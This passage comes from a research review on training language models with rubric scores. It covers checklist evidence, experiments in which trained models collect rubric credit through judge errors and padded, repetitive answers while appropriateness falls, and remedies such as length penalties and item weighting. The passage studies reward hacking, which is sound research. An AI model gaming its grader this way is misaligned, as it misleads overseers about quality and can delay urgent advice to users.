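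Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. In 2019 Wood and Pugh pointed out that the case against them rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three examinations of internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. The ratings rose with training while the checklist scores did not in only one station, and the two rose equally in 13. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, cite a review of 45 studies that concluded the evidence for checklists was stronger than people had thought.

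Studies of other skills support the same conclusion. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on ultrasound scans of the heart, and both the checklist and the global scale separated levels of expertise. The researchers suggest that the checklist may have done so because it scored each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no. In *Development and validation of clinical performance assessment in simulated medical emergencies*, 11 experts completed more items than seven novices on most of the checklists. Seven of the experts and none of the novices found out what medications the patient was taking. The novices did better at taking a temperature and examining the skin, and the researchers then dropped those two items from the final checklist.

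The reversal Hodges and colleagues found seems to be real but uncommon. It may depend on the task, since a psychiatric interview leaves more room for an expert to depart from routine than a heart scan does. It may also depend on who takes part, since Wood and Pugh compared residents with one another, while practising physicians got the low scores in the 1999 study. Global ratings have weaknesses too, as they are open to bias and an examiner can often see which candidate is experienced.

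A checklist can also reflect expertise through the choice of its items. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) took checklists of about 20 items each for six cases and had four clinicians pick the items that help distinguish between competing diagnoses. They then compared scores from the short and long lists for 155 final-year students. The short lists had higher internal consistency (0.92 against 0.80), although shorter tests are usually less reliable, and the actors who played the patients recorded the short lists' items more accurately. Scores from the short lists generalised only slightly better (0.533 against 0.504). The researchers conclude that items a student can complete without thinking do not reflect clinical reasoning and add irrelevant variation to the score.

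The problem is probably worse for a language model than for a candidate in the examination room. A candidate has 15 minutes, so asking every routine question leaves less time for the important ones, whereas a model can add another paragraph with almost no such tradeoff. Even if the rubric lists only a few of the most telling facts, the extra paragraph loses no points unless another item covers relevance or length.

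## What training on summed scores does to answers

If an extra paragraph loses no points and may meet another item, training on summed scores should make answers longer and fuller, whether or not they get better. Several research groups have trained models this way and compared their answers with those of the untrained models. In medicine, the trained models met more rubric items but lost most comparisons in which the judge did not see the rubric. Results in other fields are more mixed.

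### A better rubric score and a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts from RubricHub and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They trained on each set twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They used two judges to separate two kinds of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its developers wanted. A model can exploit the judge's mistakes, collecting points for things its answer doesn't contain. It can also properly meet rubric items that leave out part of what makes an answer good.

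When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, much of the credit gained in training came from its mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check the items for which the medical model had just begun to get credit. The three unanimously rejected 39% of this new credit early in training and 65% by the end. *Rubric Dropout* reports a similar pattern with the same weak judge. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%.

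With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the score given by the frontier models rose along with the training judge's. The medical run with this judge is more useful here because most of the new points were for items the answers actually met.

After that run, the three frontier models compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Leaving out ties, 432 prompts had a majority verdict both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, the majority preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

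The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The last column of the table gives the changes for the same trained model on HealthBench conversations.

| Rating | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
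| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** | **−1.02** | **−0.24** |

The judges' instructions probably account for some of this. Judges were supposed to count false claims and to score an answer that listed many things but got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it isn't neutral between long and short answers. The judges could decide how much each dimension mattered to the overall rating, and all three rated the trained model lower.

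The science results show the same pattern, but the effect is much weaker. The model trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons, and its overall rating fell by only 0.31.

The loss was also smaller on HealthBench. Training raised the model's benchmark score there from 0.21 to 0.31, and the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in 57% of conversations, excluding ties. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the weaker effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. Those rubrics might explain the smaller gains on HealthBench items, but not the smaller drop in the ratings, because the model never trained on them and the rubric-free judges never saw them. The prompts seem a likelier cause of the smaller drop. Over training, answers to the RubricHub prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, while answers to the HealthBench conversations grew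 only from 2,067 to 3,444.

### Which items the model learned to meet

Mahmoud and colleagues broke the gains down by the same categories they had used to sort the rubrics' weight. These are the shares of items that the medical model met before and after training with the strong judge, weighted by points:

| Kind of item | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Topic mention | 35.0% | 58.4% |
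| Entity enumeration | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific assertion | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Verified correctness | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Constraint | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Among the content items, the gains were largest on those that are easiest to satisfy. One sentence telling the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, and mentioning a topic is easier than stating a particular fact about it. But specific assertions, which carry about half the weight, also rose by more than half. So the model learned to give more of the facts listed in the rubrics, and the higher completeness ratings are probably deserved.

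The longer answers also contained more factual claims and more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers that eight checkpoints (saved versions of the model) gave to the same prompt. This removes differences in difficulty between prompts, which would otherwise hide the pattern because answers to hard questions tend to have more errors and meet fewer items. Within a prompt, the number of presence-based items met correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). Absence-based items showed almost no relationship with length or the number of claims.

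This suggests that the trained model made more errors mainly because it made more claims, and that each claim was about as reliable as before. The factual rating would still fall because its scale counts errors, with a 5 meaning one or two incorrect claims and a 3 meaning three or four. Counting errors is arguably right for a patient who might act on any sentence in the answer, but it overstates the decline in reliability for a reader who wants to know how far to trust a typical sentence.

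These correlations don't show that the mix of items caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the computing budget for only one run of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. All their judges of overall quality were language models. They checked the frontier models' verdicts on single items against those of medical and science experts, but that is weak evidence about whether the experts would have preferred the same answers.

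In *Eat Your Precision*, a second group (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger decline with the same base model and rubric data. They used a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had GPT-5.4 compare answers under Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions. The model trained on the ordinary summed score won only 3.1% of comparisons on medical prompts and 7.1% on HealthBench. In science it won 38.6%, very close to the earlier result.

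The content of the medical answers also changed in a similar way. The share of presence-based items met rose from 20.3% to 35.3%, while the share of absence-based items met fell from 40.4% to 37.2%. The answers were much longer this time, growing from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and the conciseness rating dropped from 5.58 to 1.14, nearly the lowest possible.

An example from Ryu and colleagues shows where some of that length came from. A user with a cough asks whether allergies could be the cause and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model answers, signs off with "Stay well!" and its own name, adds a note on anaphylaxis, and then starts again with a more detailed version of the same answer. After another sign-off, it begins another list of medicines, which breaks off. Most of the later material is repetition, but it includes a few new points, such as HEPA filters and another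 drug, that might each meet a rubric item.

### Coverage and appropriateness

*Eat Your Precision* and the paper by Mahmoud and colleagues both rely on a judge's general impression to show that answers got worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds a test based on physician-written criteria. Its main model was Qwen3-4B, trained three times in each field with different random seeds. The medical, writing and dialogue prompts came from RubricHub and the science prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset.

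The paper gives each medical model two scores from HealthBench:

- Rubric coverage is the usual HealthBench score, calculated from the rubric written for each conversation. It is the figure that published work normally reports.
- Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to apply across many conversations. They ask whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. About two of them apply to a typical conversation.

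The consensus criteria played no part in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both scores, so any gap between them comes from what the judge was checking.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The three runs ended with appropriateness between 24.3 and 28.4, so the drop is far larger than the variation between runs. In a model with twice as many parameters, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In another set of runs, saved every 50 steps, more than half of the drop came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

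The average answer grew almost fourfold, from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The length limit was 8,192 tokens, compared with 2,000 in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, though the reward shrank for answers longer than 4,096 tokens. In one medical emergency, the trained model doesn't tell the user to call 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer.

In the clearest example, a user writes only "My baby has a fever," and the trained model replies with 10,890 characters. Two consensus criteria apply, and a reply of a few sentences could meet both, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both unmet. The first requires a recommendation to seek care, worded urgently enough without being alarmist, and not so wordy or indirect that it could distract the parent. The second requires the model to find out the facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give conditional advice for the likely situations.

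Because the appropriateness criterion mentions wordiness, its score partly measures length, although shortening the answers did little to restore the score. The criterion is still a better test than asking for concision in general, because the physicians objected to length where it could delay care.

The measured loss depends heavily on the judge. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points and coverage rose by 17.7. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores throughout, and its appropriateness score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. The paper also compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with physicians' own on the consensus criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.62, while the average physician scored 0.65 against colleagues. It did worst on criteria about how complex a response should be, scoring 0.45 against the physicians'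 0.57, and those criteria matter when one model writes four times as much as the other. All three judges scored the trained model below the untrained one on appropriateness, so the direction of the change is fairly secure, but the figure of 28 points is much less certain.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had two judges compare about 300 pairs of answers per field, without a rubric. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the percentages below count only pairs where it chose the same answer both times.

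The consensus criteria exist only for medicine, so the paper used a second measure of appropriateness to compare fields. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers to 200 prompts in each field on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request before anything extra, adapts to the user's situation, includes only helpful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

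| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change on the four general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In all three papers, every judge that compared medical answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model more often than not. Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because the rubrics leave too many faults unpenalized, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the item scores, partly because grouping the same items recovered some of the loss. A comparison of answers before and after training fits both explanations.

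On the science prompts, the judges disagree almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, yet its own ratings on the general criteria found at most 1% of those preferred answers free of unhelpful or repeated material, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. It evidently judged the fuller answers worth their length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The prompts came from ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about the scholarly literature. Ryu and colleagues used the same benchmark, and their judge, GPT-5.4, tended not to prefer the trained model either, choosing its answers in only 16.1% of comparisons. But their models and judge instructions were different, so their result doesn't show how a third judge would rate the same answers.

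Neither judge is clearly wrong. Someone surveying a field may put up with some repetition to get every method that researchers have tried, but a parent with a feverish baby won't. More capable judges could still disagree about science unless their instructions specified who the reader was.

The paper examined whether the rubrics caused these differences. It took the untrained model's answers to 300 training prompts in each field, added material, and measured the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming something from the rubric without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lowered it by 0.8 in science. Science items often require reasoning, such as deriving a threshold energy, so a passing mention doesn't satisfy them. Adding correct and relevant but unrequested material raised the reward much more, by 22.7 points in medicine,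 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science.

This fits the large decline in medicine, where both kinds of addition raised scores the most. It doesn't explain writing, where unrequested material also raised scores considerably and the answers improved. The paper leaves the reason open but suggests that the writing models may integrate new material where the others append it. The untrained model may also have had more room to improve in writing, where its score was the lowest of the four fields (38.9). The rubrics differ too. Those for science have 7.5 items on average, some with negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32 positive ones. Four fields are too few to tell whether the task or the structure of the rubric makes the difference.

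### Gains on outside benchmarks

The same models improved on most of the outside benchmarks in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. After training in the relevant field, Qwen3-4B went from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench, from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative writing benchmark, and from 51.8 to 62.9 on ResearchQA. These tests also grade answers against lists of criteria, so they may favor coverage as the training reward does. In the blind comparisons, both judges almost always preferred the trained model's writing, which supports the gains in that field.

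Three other benchmarks don't use rubrics. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each answer with a reference answer, the dialogue model improved from 12.9 to 17.3. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the average rose from 41.1 to 44.7, but the three runs scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4, the last below the untrained model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the score fell from 65.2 to 62.6.

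The larger model's MedQA score hardly changed, going from 69.0 to 68.9, although its appropriateness score fell by more than half. The model could evidently still pick the right answer from a list of options about as often as before. But its answers to people had changed, including their length and how soon they reached the important advice.

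## Telling a preference for length from credit for coverage

In all three medical experiments, answers grew longer as rubric scores rose. This has three possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The judge may favour length itself and pass an item more readily when more text surrounds it. The rubric may list many points, so a longer answer can cover more of them and score higher even if the judge is indifferent to length. Or the longer answer may be better because it tells the reader more of what they need to know.

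### How to tell them apart

A tester can detect a preference for length by repeating or rewording parts of an answer without adding anything. A judge who only checks the items should give the padded answer the same score. To detect credit for coverage, the tester can compare two versions of an answer, one with an added point that the rubric lists and one with an equally useful point, of the same length, that the rubric omits. Only the listed point should raise a summed score. Neither test shows whether the longer answer is better. Judging that requires readers who have not seen the rubric, or criteria written independently of it. The same answer can also score higher for all three reasons, because the judge favours length, because it covers more items and because it is better.

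*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came close to running the first two tests when it edited the untrained model's medical answers. Rewording an answer raised the training reward by only 1.1 points out of 100, and naming only a general topic lowered it by 0.4, while naming a specific rubric item raised it by 7.3. So the training judge did not reward words alone. Adding unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, which is harder to interpret because the paper says no item asked for that material. Either the additions happened to meet some items, or the judge was more lenient with fuller answers.

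Mahmoud and colleagues' within-prompt correlations suggest that longer answers score higher because they cover more, rather than because the judge prefers length. A judge that favours longer answers in general should pass more items of every kind as answers grow. But length correlated much more with passing items on safety disclaimers (0.42) and specific assertions (0.37) than with passing items on style (0.11), and the correlation for constraints was slightly negative (−0.09). This isn't conclusive, since longer answers may really break more constraints, which would hide some of the judge's leniency towards them.

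Judges also differ. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Doubao-lite gave the untrained model's answers a pass where DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave them a fail on 27.5% of the physicians' positive criteria. For the trained model's much longer answers, this happened on 44–46% of the criteria. Doubao-lite may pass long answers more readily in general, or it may miss wordiness that some of those criteria forbid.

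### Two writing styles in an examination

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested for a preference for length by comparing writers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, served as six writers and answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects. The same six configurations then graded these answers, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each judge graded every sheet three times, for 3,456 grades in all. The blank sheet always got zero and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks, so the judges could at least recognise the two extremes.

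Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74, depending on the judge. But comparing the two families of writers suggests that the judges were not rewarding length itself. The Sonnet answers averaged about 520 characters and the Luna answers about 230, yet their mean scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868). At high effort, Luna beat Sonnet by 0.055 with fewer than half as many characters. Luna's scores also ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 while its answers stayed about the same length.

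Lin explains this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are compared. Suppose a question calls for three points, and terse writers use 100 characters per point while wordy writers use 230.

| Points made | Score | Terse answer (characters) | Wordy answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 100 | 230 |
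| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 200 | 460 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 300 | 690 |

Across these six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.72. But both styles average 0.67, even though the wordy answers are 2.3 times as long. The correlation arises because making more points takes more words. Using more words to make the same points doesn't raise the score. A judge that preferred length would have scored the wordy answers higher.

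The averages could also be equal if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse in substance and the judges slightly favored long answers. Lin can't rule this out with only two families of writers. Lengthening the same answers would have been a stronger test.

Still, the result makes a strong preference for length unlikely where judges have a short official answer to check against. Lin also found that the judges' agreement depended mostly on the official answer. On twelve questions, removing the rubric's criteria and levels but keeping any official answer hardly changed agreement, which went from 0.880 to 0.888 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Also removing the official answers lowered agreement to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks.

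Long open-ended rubrics are a different case. Lin's rubrics have at most four criteria, so an answer that satisfies them gains nothing from another paragraph. A medical rubric from RubricHub has about thirty items, and almost any relevant paragraph might meet one. The essays in Lin's set might have been a better guide to answers graded with long rubrics, but the six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another regardless of how much guidance the judges had, so they provide almost no evidence about length. No one trained a model on these scores either, and a small advantage for longer answers would matter most in training.

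Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,520 for the other, and scores rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 characters. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their length. The slope therefore combines credit for coverage with any preference for length. This doesn't conflict with Lin's result, because Lin compares the two columns of answers in the small table above, while Zhao and colleagues compare answers within one column.

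### Changing something other than the sum

Even if judges have no preference for length, the trained models' answers could be worse just because they are too long. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this and several other explanations by changing one thing at a time while still adding up the item scores. The table gives averages over three runs of the smaller medical model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge.

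| Training | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed score | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed score, half the length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Summed score, weak KL penalty | 12,300 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Summed score, strong KL penalty | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Summed score, reweighted items | 12,400 | 32.0 | 25.3 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points, less than the variation between runs. So the harm doesn't grow steadily with length, at least between 6,800 and 11,700 characters. Length could still matter, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and most of the damage might come with the first doubling. But a model trained on holistic scores averaged 10,700 characters and still scored 36.7 for appropriateness,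 so length can't be the only cause.

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's word probabilities move away from the original model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A weak penalty removed most of the gain in coverage and left appropriateness nearly as low, though it should have helped if the model had gone wrong only because nothing held it near its starting point. A strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but gave up two thirds of the gain in coverage. The paper concludes that the penalty works only by stopping the model from learning, which is mostly right. But the strong-penalty run was also the only one with a summed score in which answers came close to their original length, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of other changes.

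For the reweighted run, the researchers tripled the weight of the 13.5% of items tagged as critical, gave no points for formatting or duplicate items, and set a small penalty for needless tests. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, so an unlucky choice of weights is not enough to explain the damage. The test covers only one set of weights, though. If all items had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have held about 38% of the positive points after reweighting, and an answer could still have earned most of its score from other items.

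The last control replaced reinforcement learning on the summed score with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples were the answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six attempts by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, from 54.1 for the untrained model, and the HealthBench score rose to 35.1, compared with 31.9 after training on the summed score. So the dataset itself doesn't make answers worse, and a model can gain coverage without losing appropriateness. But the improvement doesn't prove that the sum alone is the problem, because supervised training also changes how the model learns. Choosing the best of six finished answers optimizes for the score much less strongly than 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The model's MedQA score also fell by 5.7 points.

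### Length penalties and length-controlled scores

The most direct remedy is to charge for length. HealthBench Professional does this in its scoring. According to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for that benchmark, the adjustment for an answer of *L* characters beyond 2,000 is

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - 0.0000294\,(L - 2000)$$

An answer of 5,000 characters loses 0.088 to the length penalty. That is enough to make repetition lower the score, but it does little to deter short additions. In a rubric of ten equal items, an answer can use 3,400 characters to meet one more item before the penalty cancels the gain. With thirty items, it can still use 1,130. In the head-injury example, the exhaustive answer led by 0.20, so it would keep its lead unless it were at least 6,800 characters longer than the short one. The penalty measures only length, so it is the same for a sentence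 about the brother's danger signs as for an equally long one about his next football match.

The length adjustment can matter a great deal when models write very different amounts. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, NAVER, 2026) describes a medical model trained partly on rubric scores. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, the adjustment lowered its score from 41.87 to 25.25 and raised GPT-5.6-sol's from 38.59 to 41.21, which put GPT-5.6-sol ahead. Since that score rose, the formula evidently also gives credit to answers shorter than the reference length.

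Length-controlled scoring estimates how much scores rise with length and subtracts that amount. Zhao and colleagues applied the slope from their two models to all ten models in their benchmark, with a separate reference length for each kind of scenario. The ranking on real laboratory reports stayed the same. On the standardised cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456.

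This method treats the whole slope as an unfair advantage, although part of it comes from correct and useful content. A model that writes more because it explains more will lose credit for the explanation. The slope also depends on the benchmark. The slope from Zhao and colleagues is about twice that of HealthBench Professional, perhaps partly because their answers are in Chinese, which conveys more in each character.

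A length penalty can also make answers too short. In *MDIA*, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, because they left out required content. Answers of 2,000–3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000–5,000 averaged 0.71. These averages compare answers to different questions, so some short answers may have scored badly for other reasons. Still, the averages give little support to a rule that shorter is always better.

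In training, developers often penalise only very long answers. All the runs with a rubric reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a penalty that was zero up to 4,096 tokens and then rose linearly to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. *EvoRubric* (2026) also uses a linear penalty that begins at 4,096 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, the trained medical model's average answer of 11,700 characters is about 2,900 tokens. The penalty therefore would not have applied to a typical answer and could do little to limit its length.

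Such a penalty can still keep answers from growing too long. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answer length stayed stable with the length penalty but grew without limit when the researchers removed it, with no matching gain in correctness. When they used GRPO with a reward for the outcome alone, however, answers shrank almost to nothing.

Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training cut a health model's average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and a version trained on human-written rubrics averaged 425. Developers may sometimes need to penalise answers for being too short. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) added a length term to a mathematics reward and improved the best validation accuracy by 4.7%, but the term appears to penalise only very short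 outputs. A fixed penalty for length would have made that problem worse.

### When breadth is the goal

For some requests, coverage is much of what the user wants. A researcher who asks which methods a field has tried needs the obscure ones as well as the famous ones. The researcher can skip a paragraph on a familiar method, but may never notice that another is missing. Each method is also more or less useful by itself, which is one of the conditions for counting items to be a fair measure.

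The ResearchQA results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* give this argument some support. The paper's main alternative to summing items gives credit for a group of items only when an answer satisfies all of them. On ResearchQA, the smaller model scored 61.1 when trained with this grouped reward and 62.9 when trained with the summed one. The larger model scored 64.9 and 65.8. Models trained with the grouped reward tended to summarize the main approaches and sometimes left out niche cases that models trained with the summed reward listed. The gap is small, and for the smaller model it varied between runs from nothing to about four points. ResearchQA itself also grades coverage.

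Even here, the fuller answers had drawbacks besides the added repetition. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings on the general criteria, the share of answers that suited the user's situation fell by 14 to 18 percentage points, while the share that dealt with the main request first rose by only one. Broad coverage also doesn't require a summed training reward. At each size, the models that learned by imitation scored slightly higher on ResearchQA (63.2 and 67.4) than the models trained with either kind of reward.

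## Normalising scores and setting weights

Instead of applying a length penalty, which doesn't change the points for any item, developers can rescale the points or set how much an item or group of items may contribute to the total. Papers call several of these operations "normalisation", but only some of them can change which answer scores highest.

### Dividing by the points available

*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and law tasks, divides each score by the points available so that prompts with different rubrics are more comparable. Gunjal and colleagues do the same in training. Without the division, a prompt with 228 available points would count for far more in a benchmark average than one with 25.

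Normalising divides the scores of all answers to the same prompt by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking. In the head-injury rubric, the exhaustive answer beats the short one by 8 to 6 before the division and by 0.8 to 0.6 after it.

GRPO goes further and removes the units altogether. If a developer multiplies every reward in a group by a positive constant *c*, the group's average and standard deviation grow by the same factor, which then cancels:

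$$\frac{cR_i-c\,\text{mean}(R)}{c\,\text{std}(R)}=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}=A_i$$

In a group of only the two head-injury answers, the short one gets −1 and the exhaustive one +1 on either scale. In practice the scale does not quite cancel, because implementations such as the one in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains AI agents with rubric rewards, notes that all items share this normalisation. Only their relative weights therefore affect the update.

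Dividing by the points available still matters in training if the reward has another part, such as a length penalty. A penalty of up to 0.5 is large beside a score between 0 and 1, but negligible beside a total of 228 points. GRPO's own division gives −1 and +1 even to two answers that score 0.79 and 0.80, so one minor item, or one mistake by the judge, can produce a full-sized update.

### A fixed budget for each category

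Normalising within categories can change the ranking. The rubric's writer sorts the items into categories, gives each category *c* a fixed share $B_c$ of the score, and divides that share among the category's items:

$$S_{\text{cat}}=\sum_c B_c\,\frac{\sum_{i\in c}w_i s_i}{\sum_{i\in c}w_i}$$

If content and quality each count for half of the score in the head-injury rubric, the short answer scores 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, because it meets four of the eight content items and both quality items. The exhaustive answer meets every content item but no quality item, so it scores 0.50. Splitting each content item into five no longer changes the scores, because 20 of 40 is still half. The short answer scores higher whenever quality counts for more than a third of the score, but in the original rubric it counted for only a fifth.

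Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, use such budgets in MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets. All the tasks share one list of 129 items in 12 categories, and between 105 and 126 of the items apply to any one task. Finance experts fixed each category's share of the score and rated every item at one of four levels of importance, worth 12, 5, 2 or 1. An item's weight is its value divided by the total for its category, multiplied by the category's share. Half of the categories are enough to show the effect:

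| Category | Items | Share of all items | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Formulas | 10 | 7.8% | 12.0% |
| Error checks | 14 | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| Structure | 27 | 20.9% | 14.0% |
| Formatting | 36 | 27.9% | 9.5% |
| Purpose and scope | 1 | 0.8% | 2.0% |

An average accuracy item carries 24 times as much weight as an average formatting item. If the experts added twenty more formatting rules, formatting would still get 9.5% of the score, split among more items. A category's share also stays the same when one of its items doesn't apply to a task. For example, the category on assumptions has seven items and 7% of the score. The item that requires a single cell to control all the dates is worth 2.94% of the score if all seven apply, and 3.21% if the item on named ranges doesn't.

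*PrismaCoder* (2026) applies a similar idea in training. Its model writes code that produces an image, and the reward normalises the rubric scores for the code and the image separately before combining them.

A category with fewer items can still have more influence than its share of the points, because an average over two items varies more than an average over eight. In the earlier case, half the answers meet each item, items correlate at 0.3 within each group, and content and quality are unrelated. If content and quality each get half the points, the two quality items account for 63% of the variation in the score. Quality would need only 44% of the points to have half of the influence.

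*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) corrects for variation item by item. It standardises each item's verdicts across the group of answers, averages them within each category using fixed weights, and then averages the categories equally. If only one answer in eight meets an item, that answer scores 2.6 standard deviations above the mean on it, compared with 1 when half the answers meet it, so the method also magnifies the effect of a judge's lone mistaken "yes". The full method raised scores on science questions by up to 7.4 points, but it also includes guided sampling for weak skills, so the gain may not come from the averaging.

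### Weighting items by importance

A category's budget sets how much it counts, but the writer still has to weight the items inside it. Gunjal and colleagues gave items labelled Essential a weight of 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. In their medical rubrics, these weights raise Essential items from 31% of the items to about 42% of the points, and lower Optional items from 22% to 9%. The labels made little difference in training. A model trained on rubrics without them scored 38.8% on a HealthBench subset, against 37.2% with them. A model trained on the Essential items alone scored 34.9%, so the other items evidently helped.

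Weights can also change as the policy learns. *CompoWorld* gives more weight to items the policy rarely satisfies, and around step 110 its score was about 0.75, compared with 0.70 without the reweighting. *MetaRubric* (2026) groups items by their role in the rubric, including how serious a failure would be, and gives more weight to groups that fail more often than average. These schemes stop mastered items from keeping their share of the reward, but they could make a lopsided rubric worse. In the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge, specific assertions had the lowest pass rate of any kind of item even after training, so a scheme that gave more weight to neglected items would have pushed the model to list still more facts.

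### Weights from pairwise comparisons

A language model can also assign the weights, but it has to judge the whole list at once. Yang and colleagues instead have a model compare every pair of items and choose which should count for more when grading answers to the prompt. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. The preferred item gets a ratio of *α* over the other, and undecided pairs get a ratio of 1.

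Suppose a rubric has three items: the answer sends the brother to hospital, lists danger signs, and explains what a concussion is. The model prefers the first to both others and the second to the third. With *α* = 2, the comparisons form this matrix:

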